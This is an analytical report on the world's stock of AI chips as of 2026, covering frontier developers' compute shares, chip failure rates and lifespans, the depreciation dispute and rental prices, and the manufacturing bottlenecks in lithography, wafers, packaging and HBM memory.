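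Much the same happened worldwide as Blackwell replaced Hopper in Nvidia's sales. By mid-2026 Blackwell chips supplied half of the world's peak arithmetic capacity and about 73 per cent of its agent capacity. The 90 per cent interval around the estimated 4.6-fold growth in agent capacity runs from 4.2 to 5.1, but it covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each type exist, not possible errors in the index itself. When Epoch AI tested a GB300 on a real model, Kimi K3, the system handled about half as much work as the index predicted. The growth estimate still holds if older chips also fall short by half, but if they come closer to their predicted speed, for instance because their software is more mature, agent capacity grew less than 4.6-fold.

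Growth in agent capacity is likely to slow in any case. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold a year earlier, and a total's growth rate tends to move towards the growth rate of the amounts added to it. Epoch AI also expects agent capacity per chip to rise only about 2.2-fold when Nvidia moves from the GB300 to its successor, Rubin.

### How much the frontier developers use

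Sales records stop at the buyer, which is often a cloud company that rents the chips to somebody else. To find out who uses them, Epoch AI combines statements about electrical power, spending on cloud services and the chip fleets of parent companies. The table gives the middle estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), in millions of H100-equivalents:

| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval, 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
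|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | OpenAI's own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Assumed share of Google's chips |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Assumed share of Meta's chips |
| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | Company statements about its data centres |

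These developers' combined compute roughly quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. Assuming a one-quarter lag, 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of the year, and these developers used about 38 per cent of them. With a two-quarter lag, their share would be a little under half, even after allowing for fewer running chips at Google and Meta.

OpenAI is the only one of the five that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. Its data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles Nvidia's overall sales a few months earlier, to allow time for installation. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment, while a GB200 needs about 2,090 watts and is 2.5 times as fast. This mix provides around 900 H100-equivalents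 per megawatt. There is a small chance that OpenAI's figures also include cooling and other building loads, in which case it had fewer chips.

OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives almost the same result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the spending method gives 506,000 and the power method 384,000. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 by the power method and 3.2-fold by the spending method. Epoch AI trusts the power figures more, which is reasonable because spending over a whole year has to be converted into capacity on a single day. The choice of method greatly affects estimates of how soon frontier developers could outgrow the world's supply, because 3.2-fold growth is barely faster than the tripling of that supply.

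The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its 2025 estimate is based on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from a memo that OpenAI wrote for investors, and OpenAI had an interest in how its rival looked. At 1.4 gigawatts, Anthropic would have about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet it reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much on compute that year. Both could be true if Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Known data centres offer some support for the estimate. Amazon sites in Indiana and Mississippi probably gave Anthropic 500,000 to 700,000 H100-equivalents, not counting the Nvidia chips and TPUs it rented elsewhere. The estimate that Anthropic's capacity grew nearly sixfold in 2025 is still doubtful, because Epoch AI based the earlier figure on spending and the later one on power.

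OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 2.9 million H100-equivalents. That was 18 per cent of those running if the total was 16 million, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of 15 to 20 per cent, or nearly a quarter if the total was only 12 million. The estimate for OpenAI probably leaves out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. Including them could raise OpenAI's total by as much as 25 per cent.

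### The uncertainty over Google and Meta

Google probably owns more AI compute than any other company, about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which perhaps 3.4 million were running. Its finance chief has said about half of its machine-learning compute serves Google Cloud. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers, and some of the other half selects advertisements or powers search and maps. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind uses 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the rest. Averaging the two gives 46 per cent of Google's running compute, or about 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

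Neither guess is based on a direct measurement. Alphabet, Google's parent, spent nearly $17 billion in 2025 on a category that is mainly shared AI research, which suggests that DeepMind's research budget was close to OpenAI's. But that sum also includes salaries, legal costs and philanthropy. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research alone took about 40 per cent of Google's compute. Adding the compute DeepMind uses to run models for consumers would leave little or nothing for Google's other internal uses, so the estimate is hard to reconcile with the finance chief's statement. Epoch AI's interval for DeepMind's share is about a third to two-thirds.

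Meta's frontier laboratory shares chips with the software that chooses posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Meta said in early 2025 that most of its capital spending that year would go to its core business, but that spending included things other than AI, so it doesn't firmly limit the laboratory's share of the chips. Later that year the company hired heavily for Meta Superintelligence Labs and promised it more compute per researcher than any rival. Epoch AI estimates the laboratory's share at about half, with an interval from 33 to 80 per cent, and calls the estimate "vibe-sy". We can't confidently rank either company's laboratory against Anthropic, and the combined share of the five developers depends heavily on both guesses.

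### Spending in 2026

Spending figures are more recent than the chip estimates. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Epoch AI also cites testimony by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, that put OpenAI's compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion.

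Anthropic's and OpenAI's spending on compute is growing faster than the world's total capacity, but their own capacity may be growing more slowly than their spending, because recent contracts suggest that the price of compute may be rising. According to Epoch AI, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, presumably Blackwells. That is about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, roughly three times the price that Epoch AI assumes for Meta's long contracts from 2025. The SpaceX contract may include extra services or a premium for quick delivery. But if other developers are paying similar prices for new capacity, part of the growth in their spending reflects higher prices.

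### What sales cannot show about demand

Sales records rule out depletion of AI chips. About two-thirds of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were sold during that year, and less than a tenth before 2024. Even if every chip sold before 2024 had gone out of use, the stock would have been only slightly smaller. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72 per cent of the compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

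Sales records are much less informative about scarcity than about how many chips exist and who uses them. If a bakery makes 100 loaves and sells out by nine each morning, its till records 100 sales whether 110 people wanted bread or 300. If it makes 200 the next year and sells out again, its sales have doubled, but the till doesn't show whether more or fewer people left without bread. Similarly, 2.5-fold growth in compute sales is consistent with demand growing 2.5-fold or fivefold.

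Reports from buyers and sellers suggest that demand for chips exceeded supply in 2026. Amazon said in February that its Trainium2 chips were fully subscribed. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and still not buy enough compute to meet full demand, partly because some of the money goes to leases and power contracts for later years. Neither statement gives the size of the shortfall. Epoch AI expects that, if current trends continue, a shortage will raise the price of the best models and move everyday users to smaller, cheaper ones. Chip sales records would not show which models those users would have preferred.

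Sales can also overstate current need if buyers hoard chips, and Epoch AI does not measure how heavily developers use their running chips. If sales growth slows while rental prices fall, buyers probably want fewer chips. If prices rise instead, producers probably cannot keep up. Rental prices rose in early 2026, by about 30 per cent as of May, which points to short supply.

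## Service records: how long chips last

The world's working stock of AI chips depends on sales and on how long the chips last. A chip's life can end when it breaks, when frontier developers stop training their largest models on it (though others may keep using it), or when it costs more to run than it earns and its owner switches it off while it still works. Claims that AI chips last "three years" or "eight years" often refer to different endings.

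### Breakage on the Titan supercomputer

One of the most detailed public records of GPU failures comes from Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran from 2012 to 2019. Titan had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues report in *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* that in the early years a GPU failure stopped a job only about once a week. Failures began to rise in July 2015, and at the worst point Titan lost an average of 12 GPUs a day. The cause was a manufacturing fault on the circuit board, not in the GPU chip. By July 2017 the laboratory had replaced about 9,500 GPUs, starting with those Nvidia expected to fail soonest. It could not replace them all because Nvidia no longer made the part.

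Many of those 9,500 GPUs still worked when technicians removed them, so nobody knows how long they would have lasted. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) therefore used survival analysis, a method common in medical research. They counted a GPU removed in working order as having survived at least until that day, as medical researchers do with a patient who leaves a trial alive. Their data covered more than 100,000 years of combined GPU service, and they found that survival depended heavily on cooling. According to ORNL's summary of the study, which has the same title, silver sulphide caused the failures by corroding a resistor on the board.

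Cold air entered the cabinets of the Titan supercomputer from below, so the GPUs in the bottom third were the best cooled. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, reads from the survival curves that more than 95 per cent of these GPUs lasted three years. At six years, survival was above 90 per cent in the lowest positions of that third and above 60 per cent in the highest. Survival across the whole machine was lower. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) covers 19,319 GPUs installed in Titan before 2016. About 22 per cent of them had one of the two main kinds of failure, often at around three and a half years. The share would probably have been higher if the laboratory had not removed so many suspect GPUs early.

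Titan's failure rate is a weak guide to today's chips, which have different boards and draw more power. But it shows that a single cheap component can disable much of a fleet within a couple of years, possibly after the manufacturer has stopped making replacements. *SSH-Net* (2026), a method for predicting when GPUs will fail, still uses the Titan data as its real-world case, which suggests that operators of newer fleets have published little comparable data.

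### Faults in Meta's training runs

The best-known figures for newer chips come from Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours. DatacenterDynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* reports that faulty GPUs caused 148 of these and the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory caused 72. Dividing by the number of chips and scaling 54 days up to a year gives the failure rate that people often quote:

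(148 + 72) / 16,384 × 365 / 54 ≈ 9% a year

Meta was counting interruptions to a job, so a fault does not necessarily mean a dead chip. If it did, about a quarter of the H100s would be gone in three years. Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures* says the 148 faults include some in NVLink, the connection between GPUs. Only three incidents in the whole period needed major manual work, and automated systems handled the rest.

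Many faulty GPUs return to service. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers two and a half years of errors on Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 GPUs. When a row of memory fails, the GPU can substitute a spare row. Other errors clear after a GPU reset or a reboot of the machine. One error took a machine out of service for 23 hours, but a reboot fixed it. Staff replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to repair their own memory. The machines were available 99.5 per cent of the time, but Cui and colleagues estimate that a large training job would need 5 to 20 per cent more GPUs than it uses, to cover for those temporarily down.

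One piece of hardware can also cause several interruptions. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent Meta training job in which seven machines caused 37 interruptions through corrupted calculations. But a count of interruptions misses chips that fail in tests between jobs, so 9 per cent isn't a strict upper limit on chip deaths.

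That later job ran on about 32,000 GPUs and had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Memory faults and faulty GPUs caused 30 per cent of the interruptions. With eight GPUs to a server, the same calculation gives about 3 per cent a year, or 5 per cent after adding all faults in a category covering both GPUs and storage drives. Meta credits the fall in GPU faults to fixes for specific problems and quicker removal of malfunctioning GPUs, so some of the improvement may come from discarding bad chips sooner.

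Other published rates are much higher. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's report that hardware in its AI clusters failed at a rate of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If none of the failed hardware had returned to service, IBM would have lost between a fifth and almost half of it each year. The number of chips that leave the stock therefore depends heavily on repairs.

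The closest measure to a retirement rate is the number of parts that technicians replace. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), which describes Meta's first large-scale use of AMD's MI350X chips, reports that the company tracks these replacements separately from training failures. The training-failure rate on those chips more than halved from its peak as engineers fixed new kinds of fault. Early failure rates can therefore make a chip look less durable than it is.

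Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026) reports that Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in February that Amazon had never retired a server with A100s, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, and that they were completely sold out. Nvidia made A100s from 2020 to 2024, so the oldest were under six years old and the newest perhaps two. Garman's statement is good evidence that old A100s were still worth running, but weak evidence of how many had failed, because a server holds several GPUs and Amazon can replace a dead one without retiring the server. Goedecke adds that Amazon may have a stockpile of spare A100s.

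Goedecke also traced the popular claim that AI chips last "three years at the most" to an anonymous X account quoting an unnamed Google engineer, probably from a paid interview. Google reportedly runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full capacity, so the claim looks wrong as a general limit on how long chips physically last.

### Four years at the frontier

Epoch AI measures how long developers use a chip design for frontier training, from the design's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. It defines a frontier model as one of the ten largest by training compute at the time of publication. It excludes any design used for such a model within the previous seven months, because developers may still train more frontier models on it. Epoch AI chose seven months because 95 per cent of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same modern design were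 shorter than that.

The five designs that qualified, starting with Nvidia's V100, had a median frontier life of 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years, but developers at that time used many kinds of chip and trained only about two frontier models on each.

Five designs are a small sample, and the measured lifespans could be too long or too short. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the lifespans slightly too long. Leaving out designs still in use probably makes them too short, since a design that stays at the frontier for six years is counted only after it leaves. The Titan study avoided this problem by including surviving chips in its calculation. Epoch AI also could not identify the chips used to train nine frontier models that might have affected the result.

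The 3.9 years are counted from the design's release, so most individual chips spend less time than that at the frontier. A developer that buys a chip two years after its release can expect to use it for frontier training for about two years. After that, the chip is usually moved to other work. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) describes a typical path from training in the first two years to serving users in the next two, then to less urgent work such as processing documents in bulk. A frontier developer may therefore need to buy new training chips every few years, even though the old ones remain in the world's stock.

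### The dispute over depreciation

When a company buys a chip, it spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chip, which is called depreciation. A $36,000 chip costs $6,000 a year on a six-year schedule and $12,000 a year on a three-year one. The longer schedule makes profits look higher in the early years.

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry, famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, accused the large cloud companies of abusing depreciation schedules by lengthening them while buying Nvidia equipment with a product cycle of only two to three years, according to *Tech investor Michael Burry alleges accounting irregularities at hyperscalers*. He called the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era" and estimated that it would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

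Old chips can stay in use even when new models come out frequently, so Burry's argument needs a reason why the new chips would make the old ones unprofitable. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by the technology lawyer Mihir Kshirsagar, gives one. Many data centres cannot get more electricity, so an old chip uses power that a new one could use to do far more work.

Ma (2025), in *What happens to old AI chips?*, reports three replies from the research firm Alpine Macro. Better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. Serving finished models to users often doesn't require the latest chips, and demand for it is growing. China also wants far more chips than it can make or legally import. SiliconANGLE likewise expects old chips to find new work, though it thinks cloud companies will shorten their schedules from six years to five. (Many of the companies it covers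 are sponsors or clients of its publisher.)

Kshirsagar tested whether the market for old chips could support a life of five or six years. Nvidia was selling more than $115 billion of data-centre equipment a year, and he doubted that the smaller companies that might buy it used could absorb so much. He also thought frequent new generations would push down the price of old chips before buyers could absorb the previous batch. Finally, he looked at rents, since renting a chip is a close substitute for buying one used. The hourly rent for an H100 had fallen from a peak of over $8 to $2.10 in December 2025, and an A100 rented for $1.35. He concluded that these rents covered little more than the cost of running the chips.

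That conclusion looks too strong. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1,450 watts, which at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour costs 15 cents an hour. Cooling, space and staff would have to add about $1.95 an hour to use up the $2.10. The fall in rents was still a serious problem for anyone who had bought H100s expecting to charge $8.

### Rents rise in 2026

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed for another four years. Patel, in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, explains that as older contracts expire, the chips go to whoever will pay most. Patel runs SemiAnalysis, which helps arrange rentals, so he has some interest in a busy market.

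Kshirsagar's price data came from a company called Silicon Data, whose later figures weaken his argument. According to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* ("Compute still short, rents for Nvidia's older GPUs rise instead of falling"), an H100 cost just under $2 an hour to rent at the start of 2026 and nearly $3 by August. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its list price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October. According to Shanghai Metals Market's *A100 monthly rental prices catch up, H200 long-term contract leasing exceeds 130,000*, the lowest A100 rent around Shanghai rose 8.6 per cent in one day.

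In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published rental data from another provider, Ornn. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that H100 rents had risen 35 per cent since January and H200 rents 160 per cent, and that even six-year-old A100s cost more than at the start of the year. The Russian article *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) ("AI brings old Nvidia graphics cards back into service") gives the rises as 54 and 143 per cent, but these figures seem to be the result of confusing the rise since January with the gap between actual rents and a six-year depreciation schedule. The article also reports that rents for most chips fell in the first quarter, when SemiAnalysis found contract prices rising. The sources may be measuring different parts of the market, but they agree that rents were well up by the autumn.

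At the August prices, an operator short of electricity had only a modest reason to scrap H100s to make room for B200s. A B200 rented for about $5.65 an hour. If it draws as much power as a GB200, about 2,090 watts, it displaces 1.4 H100s, which together rented for about $4.30. The switch would bring in an extra $1.35 an hour, or about $12,000 a year. The new chip costs around $37,000 without the rest of its server, so it would take more than three years to pay for itself.

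So a two- to three-year economic life was wrong for the H100, whose design was already about four years old. Burry could still be right about chips bought in 2026. The H100's long life depends on the shortage, and SemiAnalysis notes that higher rents extend the useful life of existing GPUs. If supply catches up with demand, rents will fall and owners will retire old chips sooner. Owners therefore retire chips most slowly when chips are scarcest, which eases a shortage slightly.

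### How much of new production goes on replacement

If every chip lasts exactly L years, the chips that retire this year are those sold L years ago. If sales multiply by g each year, replacing the retired chips takes 1/g^L of this year's sales. With a five-year life and compute sales growing 2.5-fold a year, as they have recently, that is 1/2.5^5, or about 1 per cent.

| Yearly growth in sales | 3-year life | 5-year life | 6-year life |
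|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 6% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 1.2-fold | 58% | 40% | 33% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

While sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock of chips depends little on whether Burry or the cloud companies are right, or on how many chips break. Even if every fault in the Llama 3 run had been a dead chip, replacing 9 per cent of the world's stock would have taken less than 6 per cent of the compute sold in the year to mid-2026.

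The table measures compute, which understates the cost of replacing old chips less than it may seem to. Spending on chips has grown about 1.7-fold a year, and at that rate chips bought five years ago cost 7 per cent of what buyers spend today. Replacing their compute takes only 1 per cent of today's spending because new chips do much more per dollar.

Once sales stop growing, the share that goes to replacing old chips rises quickly. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year and then stay flat, and chips last five years, replacements make up about 3 per cent of sales in the first flat year, then 6, 16 and 40 per cent in the next three. In the fifth year all sales are replacements, so the stock of chips stops growing.

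Sales would have to fall by more than 97 per cent for the stock to shrink in the first year after such a boom. If chips lasted only three years, a fall of 84 per cent would be enough. By the fifth year of flat sales, any fall would shrink the stock. The chips sold in 2025, which made up about two-thirds of all the compute sold until then, will be five years old in 2030. If new chips are scarce that year, owners can keep the old ones that still work running past their planned retirement, as they did with A100s in 2026.

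## Factory capacity and prices: how fast new chips can be made

How long AI chips stay scarce depends on how quickly factories can make more of them. Processor plants and memory plants both need lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto wafers, silicon discs about 30 centimetres across. A packaging plant then joins processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) into a finished AI chip. Extra output at one stage cannot make up for a shortage at another, so a company with enough processors for 100 chips but enough memory for 60 can finish only 60.

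### Lithography machines

The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. ASML shipped 44 of its standard EUV machines in 2025 and planned about 65 for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026). In July ASML (2026) announced that it would raise capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and was looking into another 30 per cent for 2028. Together these increases would bring capacity to about 110 machines a year.

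By October, ASML expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028, according to CNA's *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply* (2026). It has started a major expansion in Eindhoven, but the first phase won't be ready until 2029. Faster machines will help sooner. A model due in early 2027 processes up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one, and ASML also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own.

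Wafer capacity would grow even if ASML's output stayed constant, but growth of 30 per cent a year in new machines is far slower than the 2.5-fold yearly growth in AI compute sales. Better chip designs explain part of the difference. Manufacturers have also shifted wafers from other products to AI chips, which can't go on indefinitely.

### Processor wafers

Nvidia's Rubin, Google's newest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all moved to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's N3 manufacturing process at about the same time. The market research firm TrendForce says, in UDN's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺* ("AI competition becomes a supply-chain arms race"), that TSMC is for now the only supplier of AI wafers of this generation. Samsung and Intel are behind, and designers commit to a chip one to three years before production, so they can't quickly switch to a rival.

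SemiAnalysis thinks TSMC misjudged the AI boom. It found that TSMC's capital spending did not pass its previous peak until 2025, although the AI build-out began in late 2022, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). TSMC now has to build and equip new cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, and SemiAnalysis expects it to fall short of demand for at least two years. A Taiwanese broker cited in UDN's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* ("Strong TPU and AWS demand raises estimates of TSMC's packaging capacity") estimates the shortfall at 15 to 20 per cent in 2027.

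High memory prices have weakened phone sales, so phone makers are giving up wafer capacity that TSMC can use for AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the N3 wafers meant for phones would make about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. It expects AI's share of N3 wafers to rise from just under 60 per cent in 2026 to 86 per cent in 2027.

If total N3 output stayed the same, raising AI chips' share from 60 to 86 per cent would give them 43 per cent more wafers, but raising it from 86 to 100 per cent would add only another 16 per cent. After that, AI chip production on N3 could grow only as fast as TSMC adds capacity or designers get more out of each wafer.

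### Packaging

TSMC also dominates packaging. Its method, CoWoS, sets processors and stacks of HBM side by side on a thin layer that carries data between them. The research firm DIGITIMES expects 26 million high-end AI chips to ship worldwide in 2027, about 86 per cent of them in TSMC packages, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍* ("TSMC to dominate advanced packaging in 2027"). The packaging companies ASE and Amkor take some of the overflow. Intel has a competing method, which Amazon plans to use for some Trainium3 chips in 2027 and Google plans to use for its TPU v9 in 2028.

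Estimates of how fast TSMC is expanding differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives a capacity of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027. TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) reports 130,000 at the end of 2026 and 260,000 at the end of 2028, a doubling in two years instead of one.

The evidence on the shortage is also mixed. World Journal's *台積電號召夥伴 加入衝刺先進封裝* (2026) ("TSMC calls on partners to join its packaging push") relayed investors' estimates that the gap between supply and demand would shrink from about 20 to 10 per cent during 2026. TrendForce expects a slight improvement in 2027. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC is considering a price rise of up to 20 per cent, and that suppliers of packaging tools now take as long as eight months to deliver, up from three to six. To get equipment sooner, TSMC has reportedly stopped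 haggling over its price. Testing also takes longer, perhaps seven times as long for a Rubin chip as for a Hopper.

Even with those delays, packaging is probably the quickest stage to expand, because an eight-month wait is short compared with the time it takes to build a memory plant.

### Why HBM takes up so much factory space

HBM consists of stacked DRAM chips, the same kind of short-term memory that phones and computers use. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make most of it. They stack eight or twelve chips and connect them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. The chips need extra room for those wires and for many more data connections, so a wafer holds fewer bits than a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Stacking also wastes some chips, because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each of twelve layers has a 98 per cent chance of surviving, only 78 per cent of stacks will work.

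Overall, according to The Decoder, HBM uses about three times as much wafer capacity as ordinary DRAM for the same amount of memory. Suppose a plant processes 100 wafers a month, each yielding three units of ordinary memory, and switches 20 of them to HBM. It now makes 20 units of HBM and 240 of ordinary memory. Its total output has fallen from 300 units to 260, although it still processes 100 wafers a month.

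The ratio could approach four to one with the latest generation, HBM4, which SK hynix expected to outsell its predecessor by the end of 2026. This is one reason new memory plants may relieve the shortage less than their size suggests. SK hynix's managers argue that more factories don't necessarily mean more supply, because HBM needs ever more production resources (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会：DRAM和HBM产能售罄至2029年*, "Demand is twice supply").

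Chip designers can make the memory supply go further by using less of it per chip. Nvidia is reportedly considering memory stacks of eight layers instead of twelve for Rubin Ultra. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张* (2026) ("Strong AI demand tightens memory supply") explains that each GPU would have a third less HBM, so the same DRAM could supply 50 per cent more GPUs. But each unit of memory would cost 10 to 20 per cent more, because every stack needs a base chip regardless of its height. A count in H100-equivalents would include the extra GPUs without adjusting for their smaller memories.

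### How far memory falls short

Maruccia's *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand* cites analysts' estimates, reported by the newspaper Nikkei Asia, that supply will meet only about 60 per cent of demand for HBM by the end of 2027. He adds that makers would have to raise output by about 12 per cent a year to close the gap, while the research firm Counterpoint projects 7.5 per cent. These figures can't all describe the same shortage, because growing by 7.5 per cent a year instead of 12 per cent for two years would leave output only 8 per cent too low, not 40 per cent. The growth rates probably refer to memory as a whole, which is less scarce than HBM.

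SK hynix gave a more extreme figure for HBM, telling investors in October 2026 that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. That figure may include duplicate orders, since customers can ask Samsung and Micron for the same memory. Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (2026) reports a lower estimate for the whole industry from Chey Tae-won, chairman of SK hynix's parent group. In March, he put the supply of memory wafers at more than 20 per cent below demand.

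### Prices

Large buyers usually negotiate memory prices each quarter. For ordinary DRAM, these contract prices rose by 45 to 50 per cent in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce figures in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce forecast a further rise of 90 to 95 per cent for the first quarter of 2026. ITHome reports rises of about 80 per cent in the second quarter and 40 per cent in the third. If the first-quarter forecast was right, prices rose almost fivefold over the first three quarters of 2026.

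*Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad* (Herbst, 2026) reports a similar jump in the price of one common 16-gigabit chip, from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

Much higher prices led to little extra memory supply at first. In the last quarter of 2025, Samsung and SK hynix raised shipments by a few per cent and Micron's fell by about 4 per cent, yet the industry's revenue grew by 29 per cent. By the third quarter of 2026, revenue had reached $193 billion, more than three times its level in the last quarter of 2025. That figure comes from UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%* (2026) ("North American cloud companies' extra orders lift DRAM revenue"), which also puts the combined market share of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron at 87 per cent.

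TrendForce expected ordinary DRAM prices to rise by only 10 to 15 per cent in the last quarter of 2026. Long-term contracts now cap the price of nearly half of all purchases, which can slow the rise in average prices even if the supply of memory does not grow. Makers of phones and computers are also close to the most they can pay. Slower price increases therefore do not necessarily mean that the shortage is ending.

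Prices are stronger evidence of scarcity than executives' statements, but they don't show how much of the memory being bought is needed now and how much is being stored. PC makers have kept buying because they expect tight supplies in 2027, and CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone* describes reports of hoarding by street traders and major manufacturers. TechRadar's *'The memory chip market is heading toward a severe shortage'* (2026) reports an estimate that Samsung and SK hynix hold less than ten days' stock. Stocks that low could result from heavy use of memory or from buyers moving it into their own warehouses.

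Nvidia's reported plan to use shorter memory stacks is harder to explain by hoarding. A company that was only building a reserve would have little reason to redesign its best chip to use less memory, at a higher cost per unit.

### Order books

Memory makers have sold much of their future output. SK hynix (2026) has long-term agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. It has also called its memory "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes demand still under discussion as well as signed contracts, according to the full statement quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026). Signed contracts therefore cover much less of its output than "sold out" suggests.

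Micron's customers have committed to more than three-quarters of its 2027 output, according to 鲍 (2026) in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点* ("Micron call: 75 per cent of 2027 capacity sold"). Its long-term agreements are "take-or-pay", so customers must pay even if they don't take delivery. Rooprai, in *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells*, puts contracted future revenue at about $150 billion and customers' financial commitments at $32 billion, mostly in cash deposits.

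Cash deposits make duplicate orders expensive, so they are good evidence that customers expect to need the memory. But they cover only about a fifth of the contracted revenue, and Micron depends on customers being able to pay the rest when it is due.

A contract doesn't guarantee delivery either. Gerry Chen, who runs the Taiwanese memory company Team Group, told investors in November that suppliers weren't delivering enough under its contracts. The company had to buy on the spot market, for immediate delivery, at 30 to 50 per cent above contract prices. Chen sells memory and profits from the shortage, but Team Group would presumably avoid paying such a premium if it could.

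### What phones and computers can still give up

Data centres will use 50 to 70 per cent of the memory chips made in 2026, according to estimates in CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. Data-centre operators can outbid makers of phones, laptops and cars, for whom memory can account for up to 30 per cent of the cost of parts. In February the research firm Gartner expected phone shipments to fall by 8.4 per cent in 2026. By November another firm, IDC, expected a fall of 16.7 per cent.

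Diverting memory to data centres eases the AI shortage but leaves less for other buyers. If data centres use half of the world's memory, taking the rest would double their supply. If they already use 70 per cent, taking the rest would add only 43 per cent, and less if makers turned the freed wafers into HBM. In practice data centres can't take everything, because people will still pay for some phones and cars.

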